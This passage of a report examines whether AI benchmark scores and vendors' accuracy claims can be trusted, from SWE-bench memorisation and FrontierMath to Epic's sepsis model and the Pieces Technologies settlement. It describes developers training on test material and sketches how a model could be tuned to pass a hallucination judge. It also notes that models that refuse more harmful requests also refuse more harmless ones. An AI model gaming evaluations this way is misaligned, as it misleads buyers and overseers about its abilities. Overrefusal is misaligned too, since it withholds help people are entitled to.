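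A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed uneven quality on early problems in the software that ran the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun has had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama. His remark supports the charge that Meta selected models for their scores, but he probably wasn't speaking from first-hand knowledge, and the remark does not concern training on test questions.

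### Training on material from the test

Developers also receive data from Chatbot Arena that they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it. Some prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of the same model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

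| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena objects that the result may not carry over to Chatbot Arena, because people vote there, whereas a language model judges Arena-Hard. That is a fair criticism of the claim about Chatbot Arena, but it makes the experiment more relevant to tests with automatic judges, where a developer could apparently gain a lot by training on similar prompts. However, the new training data may have improved the model's conversation in ways that a multiple-choice test like MMLU would not detect.

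The experiment did not involve a hallucination judge, so it does not show whether any developer has tuned a model against one such as Vectara's HHEM. A developer could easily do so by generating thousands of summaries, scoring them with HHEM's free version and training the model to write more like those that pass. A low hallucination rate would not prove this, since a model that sticks to its source also gets a low rate. Better evidence would be training records, or a hallucination rate that rises much more than rival models' rates when another judge scores the same summaries.

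Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark's questions by writing new ones of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school arithmetic problems written to resemble those in the public benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop.

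Memorisation has become a bigger concern on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks from public Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experts remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, but no longer reports scores on it. The company gives two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

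OpenAI had engineers review 138 coding benchmark tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests reject correct solutions because they require a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the software project had added in a later release. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

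OpenAI's other reason is that models have memorized answers. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, and found that all three had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a fragment of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have leaked some, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

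A model can memorize benchmark tasks without its developer cheating, because the projects are public and many developers train on public code, which includes the fixes. OpenAI gives examples of memorized tasks but does not estimate how many points memorization adds to each model's score. A GSM1k-style comparison on new tasks could provide that estimate.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but has since withdrawn the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes would be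 on broken tasks by the first count, and at least 105 by the second. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, which may explain many of these passes. Lucky guesses and memorization could explain others.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following April, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, measured about 10% for the released model (Dataconomy, 2025). Chance can't explain the gap, because even on 200 problems the standard error of the difference would be less than 4 points.

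The settings and the model version might explain the gap between the 25% and Epoch's score. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model use a lot of computing power on each answer. The released o3 was also a version tuned for chat and products. OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. As with Maverick, people who read only the headline score learned little about the model they could buy.

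OpenAI's access to the problems made the gap look worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder.

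If later OpenAI models had learned the solutions to FrontierMath problems, they should score higher on the problems OpenAI has than on those Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI published scores on both sets for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them back |
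|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4 the difference is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if OpenAI had trained on the solutions. On the easier tiers it is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The held-back problems may also differ in difficulty from the rest. These results give no good reason to think that OpenAI trained on the solutions, though they could not rule out a small advantage and they are for later models than o3.

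In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, so the older scores are less precise than they looked.

### Ordinary reasons why reruns disagree

The number of tries affects real scores, as it did in the invented example of the lease model. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs. Some of the problems it solved differed between runs, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a score of 17% when counting problems solved in either run.

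Tools matter more on tasks that take many steps. Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's model o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter (2025) calls this gaming, but allows that OpenAI's changes to the test "could perhaps be justified". Such gaps can arise from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and guides it through a task. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers and their customers have good reason to use the scaffold that suits the model, so a reported score may be honest but still useless for comparison with a rival's.

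Developers often compare their models with rivals' models without testing them all under the same setup. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on models with published weights copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Only eight reran the rival models under one setup. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they cannot run a rival's model.

Developers may also leave out part of a test for technical reasons. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70%, but its score on the full test could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved.

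Outside testers also make mistakes, which can make a model look worse than it is. They often reach a model through another company's servers. Epoch found that some of these servers cut answers short, returned empty answers or rejected requests when busy, and one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on one test differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. An auditor who gets a lower score than the vendor should check for such faults before accusing the vendor.

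Similar faults occur when no vendor has anything to gain. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an academic rerun of three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On one test, the official run and the rerun used different examples, although both followed the same recipe. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score.

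Even repeating a test with the same setup can produce a very different score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. A developer who ran the test once could report either extreme in good faith, and one who ran it 23 times and published the best result would gain more than 7 points over the average. Some of the variation comes from the judge, which writes new marking criteria for each run.

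The judge's instructions also affect the result. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a judge score the same Arena-Hard answers again, the total score changed by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. When the judge had to return only a label, the total score fell by 4.09 points. A vendor and an auditor could therefore report scores several points apart for identical answers.

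### Where outside reruns match the developer's figure

Reuel and colleagues found results from both developers and outsiders for only 12 of 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Epoch AI provided the clearest confirmation by comparing eight companies' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with those from its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
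|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, even for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. It notes that developers could have inflated these scores by taking the most common of many answers, as the invented lease developer did, but finds no sign that they had. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven exceed Epoch's by 1.1 points, which is small enough to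 be chance and would hardly matter to a buyer if it were real.

Epoch's test is somewhat lenient, though. Its standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about what a sample of 198 questions would produce, but the developers used the same questions, so the choice of questions should cause little disagreement. With margins this wide, the test would miss an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points. It also covers only one model per company, on a benchmark that is unusually simple to rerun. A tester needs little more than a prompt, a question and four possible answers. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the scores stayed between 74% and 80%, about the same spread as repeated runs of one setup. Coding and research tasks leave a developer many more choices, and an outside tester would have to know all of them to repeat the result.

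## Whether benchmark scores predict performance where a system is used

An outside tester who reproduces a developer's GPQA Diamond score confirms how the model does on 198 science questions, but a buyer needs to know how a product will do on the buyer's own work. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses the term "predictive validity" for the degree to which a score predicts performance after deployment. To check it, researchers need both a reported score and a measurement from the place where people use the system. Such pairs are rare, and many of the best come from hospitals, which record what happened to each patient.

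### How closely benchmarks resemble real work

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The search started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and chose the 445. For each benchmark, an expert recorded what its makers meant to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

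- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, while 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

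Many benchmarks also reuse readily available questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also examined how researchers designed the benchmarks, but an artificial task can still predict real performance.

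Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 100 works that criticise benchmarks. They found these by starting with well-cited critiques and following their references and later citations. The works date from 2014 to 2024, and more than half are from 2023 or later. The team sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, narrow scope, commercial incentives and gaming. Because they collected only critical works, their review identifies possible problems but cannot establish how common they are.

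Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by over 20%. A hospital would want such a tool for untreated patients, who have no drain. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study that compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted help with and found no benchmarks for the most urgent requests.

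Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often use a language model to play the customer, which can distort the scores. Caban describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Caban also cites an airline-booking test on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

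### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic's evidence came from tests on patient records at three sites, so it was closer to real use than most benchmarks.

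Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which (about 12%) involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged stays, or about one in 38, were of patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

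The difference came largely from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition less useful to hospitals and patients.

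According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals must do before using the model, and that they had used a low alert threshold. The point about tuning may be fair, but the threshold can't explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught even fewer cases than the third it did catch.

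Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, later pooled outside tests of five Epic tools:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside studies, pooled | Range across outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
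| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration index was almost exactly right on average, but a hospital that relied on it could have seen anything from 0.63 to 0.85. Differences in the patients studied probably explain part of the gap for the mortality tool. Two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer, and it is harder to predict who will die when everyone is seriously ill. But the third study, of more than 200,000 older adults, found only 0.82.

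### Epic's revised model

Epic's reported scores for the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, were a better guide to performance in hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four US health systems, based on 227,091 patient visits. The second version also did better than the original at all four. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned.

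Even an accurate AUROC leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know, including what share of flagged patients will have the condition. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92, and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were false because sepsis was much rarer among its patients (1.8%, compared with 6.4%).

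The threshold doesn't transfer well either. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

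Two more studies show how much the AUROC can change even when the model's predictions stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the revised model on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts using three official definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used one definition but varied how it counted predictions.

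| Study | Method of scoring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition for public health surveillance | 0.85 |
| | Definition common in clinical research | 0.89 |
| | Definition based on a Medicare quality measure | 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One score per hospital stay | 0.86 |
| | Hourly checks throughout the stay | 0.62 |
| | Hourly checks, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |

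The usual method, which uses one score per hospital stay, makes the model look better than it would in practice. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which nobody could have picked out in advance. They did not count earlier false alarms for those patients. Nurses have to deal with each alert as it comes, and the hourly method gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 by the usual method.

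The size of this effect is uncertain. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour horizon, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Their hospitals had tuned the model, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version, and the two teams grouped the predictions differently. But a contract requiring "an AUROC of at least 0.85" would be almost meaningless unless it specified the patients, the definition of sepsis and the method of counting.

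### Legal research tools

Vendors of legal research tools made stronger claims than Epic and published less to support them. Some promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that document search reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such tools with over 200 legal questions. The researchers registered the study's design in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for.

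The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

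The study's first version, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. In a statement quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research it was not designed for. The objection was reasonable, because that tool searches only a collection of guides and templates. But LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool several times and Thomson Reuters had refused. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* defends the company, saying that it had not yet given the tool to any academic institution. The researchers later got access and added the Westlaw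 tool to the study.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study did. It still used the study in its marketing, advertising its lead over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*.

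Chance cannot explain the difference between 90% and 42%, since the standard error on 200 questions is about 3.5 points, but the choice of questions might. Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions partly to find weaknesses, and some contained false assumptions, such as that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. If the Westlaw tool got 95% of routine questions right and 35% of difficult ones, it would score 90% on a test with 92% routine questions and 42% on a test with 12%. The two sides may also have marked incomplete answers differently.

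The study's rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a particular law firm will see errors, and Thomson Reuters was right that customers' questions matter. Still, a firm can inspect the researchers' definitions and questions, but it has no way to check a vendor's internal accuracy figure. Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, encouraged customers to compare the products themselves, which is good advice for a firm with a few hundred past research questions and the lawyers to mark the answers.

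### Two kinds of hallucination rate

Part of the dispute over legal tools concerned what to call a hallucination. A citation can be called "hallucination-free" because the case exists, even if the case does not support the sentence that cites it. Public benchmarks differ even more. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's summarization benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of over 10%. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

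These are different generations of models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the test. But it would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's models had become several times less reliable while Google's had improved. Vectara's rate covers all the summaries that a model writes, while the AA-Omniscience rate leaves out every question that it answered correctly. To get the share of all questions with a false answer, a buyer has to multiply:

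false answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × hallucination rate

A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer false answers overall if the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 50% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 30% of the rest, while another answers 80% correctly and gives false answers to 60% of the rest. The second model has twice the hallucination rate but gives false answers to 12% of all questions, compared with 15% for the first.

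### The same model in a different setup

A product's setup can matter as much as its model. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were about a third of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the website.

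The nonprofit's reply weakens Anthropic's explanation, at least for ordinary users of the website. Either way, a test through the developer interface would be more relevant to a company that uses that interface to build its own voter-information service.

Results can also change from one day to the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and others presented rules for only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A benchmark of settled facts would miss both problems, and a test on a single day could miss inconsistent answers.

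### How well one score predicts another

Despite these failures, different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. A buyer can therefore expect a model that ranks high on one test of general ability to rank high on most others, even if nobody has tested it on the buyer's exact task.

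Summarization was the exception among the abilities tested, so a high rank for reasoning or knowledge is weaker evidence that a model writes good summaries. A buyer who wants summaries should look for a test of summarization.

Safety scores were much less consistent. Benchmarks meant to measure the same quality, such as bias, often ranked the models differently, and some rankings were nearly unrelated. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several distinct problems, so the disagreement doesn't mean the tests are bad. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a vendor that reports only its score on harmful requests leaves out a likely drawback.

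Some safety scores seem to measure general ability. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is given a passage about Maria and John going to the gym and has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. An agency that requests bias scores under the White House's purchasing memo could easily receive a BBQ score.

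Agreement between two tests can also come from the way they are scored. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same answer format ranked models more similarly, and that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. The effect was strongest for tests judged by a language model. When two such tests agree about a product, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, because their judges may favor similar answers.

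Correlations across many models also exaggerate how much a score helps with a close choice. The 53 models ranged from very small to some of the largest available, and almost any sensible test would separate them. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 across all models, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among five bidders whose scores on the first test have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the expected correlation falls to about 0.38. The first test is useful for excluding weak models but gives little help in picking the best of the five.

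A score can be useful for comparison even when it is wrong, as with Epic's sepsis models. The company's figures greatly overstated how well the original model performed in outside hospitals. But its figures were better for the revised model, which did outperform the original at every site where Wong and colleagues compared the two.

### When a general score is enough for a purchase

A general benchmark score is usually enough to draw up a shortlist. It can also be enough to choose a product if the work is varied and low-risk, the product scores far above the alternatives, and staff will notice and correct its mistakes. An office that wants help drafting routine emails, for example, has little reason to commission its own test.

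The cost of errors is a rough guide to whether a buyer should run its own trial. Suppose a city processes 10,000 leases a year and is choosing between two products with similar benchmark scores, whose accuracy on those leases might differ by 5 percentage points. The worse product would make 500 more errors a year. If staff catch each error and fix it for $5, choosing the worse product costs $2,500, and a $10,000 trial is not worth running. If each error leads to a missed deadline that costs $500, choosing the worse product costs $250,000, far more than the trial.

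General scores are a poor basis for a purchase when the contract sets a numerical limit, because the limit applies to the buyer's own cases. The same is true when serious errors are rare or hard to see, or when the buyer's setup differs from the one the vendor tested. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues did their study, ran Epic's revised sepsis model this way for nearly six months before considering whether to use it.

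## Enforcement cases over vendors' accuracy claims

A hospital that tests a model without using its output in care can find out that an advertised figure is wrong before anyone relies on it. Once buyers have relied on the figure, US consumer-protection authorities may act under ordinary law on deceptive marketing. The Texas attorney general did this in 2024 against a company whose software summarises hospital records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has done so against sellers of AI text detection, face recognition and weapons scanners. All four companies settled.

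### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The attorney general's office concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The press release does not include a corrected rate.

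Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. This is the 1 in 100,000 figure written as a percentage, but a hospital could easily mistake it for additional evidence.

The company had published a much higher figure a year earlier. Its press release of August 2023 gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" in the summary and a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%" in the text (Pieces Technologies, 2023). These agree if the first figure is a proportion, but a reader who took it as a percentage would understate the rate by a factor of 100. The 5.4 million summaries the company had generated by September 2024 would contain 5,400 severe hallucinations at a rate of 0.1%, and 54 at the later rate of 1 in 100,000. The lower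 figure may reflect real progress, since the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was "improving rapidly".

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of danger to the public. It also said it had spent several years developing its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity because no industry-wide system existed.

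Pieces had a fair reason to write its own standard, since no common one existed. But this meant that Pieces decided which errors were severe, and a hospital could not interpret the rate without knowing how it decided. A dangerous omission, such as a missing allergy, might not count at all. TechTarget describes a 2026 study in which physicians found hallucinations in 2% of AI-written discharge summaries and omissions in 25%. If Pieces's software had hallucinated equally often, the advertised rate would have been accurate only if at most one in 2,000 hallucinations was severe. The study tested a different system, so it cannot show that the rate was false.

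The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which, under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* provision, a company gives in writing and a district court must approve. It is not an admission, but breaking it later is prima facie evidence of a violation. Pieces has to:

- define any metric or benchmark that it uses to advertise its AI's output and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate the product's performance
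- tell customers what types of data and models it used in training
- explain the product's intended use and its known limitations, including risks to patients
- warn of known misuses and give users what they need to notice patterns of inaccurate output

Pieces paid no penalty. The assurance lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to rescind it after one year. It also binds successors, which matters because Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and used its technology in a product called SmarterNotes (Dallas Innovates, *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*).

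### How much review a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires

Nobody outside the dispute can tell from the public statements how many summaries Pieces reviewed, but it is easy to calculate how many it would have needed. Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

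(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 summaries without errors. That limit is low enough to support the company's 2023 figure. Establishing a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries without errors.

Reviewers also miss errors, just as an automatic judge does. If they catch a share *s* of severe hallucinations, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so reviewers who miss half of them need twice as many summaries. Finding even one or two errors raises the requirement further:

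| Severe errors found | Summaries needed if reviewers catch all errors | Summaries needed if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 949,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,259,000 |

Pieces had enough summaries for this, but reading them would have taken a lot of time. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that a well-trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working for a year. Someone looking only for severe errors could go much faster, but at five minutes per summary the work would still take 25,000 hours.

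The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, roughly 14 summaries each, and a false diagnosis in Monday's summary could easily reappear in Tuesday's. In the extreme case, if each patient's summaries were either all right or all wrong, a review of the whole million that found no errors would provide only 72,000 independent observations and a limit of about 1 in 24,000.

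A company might instead count only the errors it learns about. D Magazine describes how a second AI system flagged questionable summaries for Pieces's own physicians to correct, after which the treating doctor could edit the text. This is a sensible way to protect patients but would be a weak way to measure errors, because the company would not count an error that the second system missed and a busy doctor overlooked. If 1 in 10,000 of the 5.4 million summaries contained a severe hallucination (540 in all) and the company learned of 5% of them, it would count 27 and could report a rate of 1 in 200,000, one-twentieth of the true rate.

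Pieces also said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract. A guarantee is usually stronger evidence than an advertisement, but the value of this one would depend on who looked for errors and who decided which were severe.

### Workado's 98.3%

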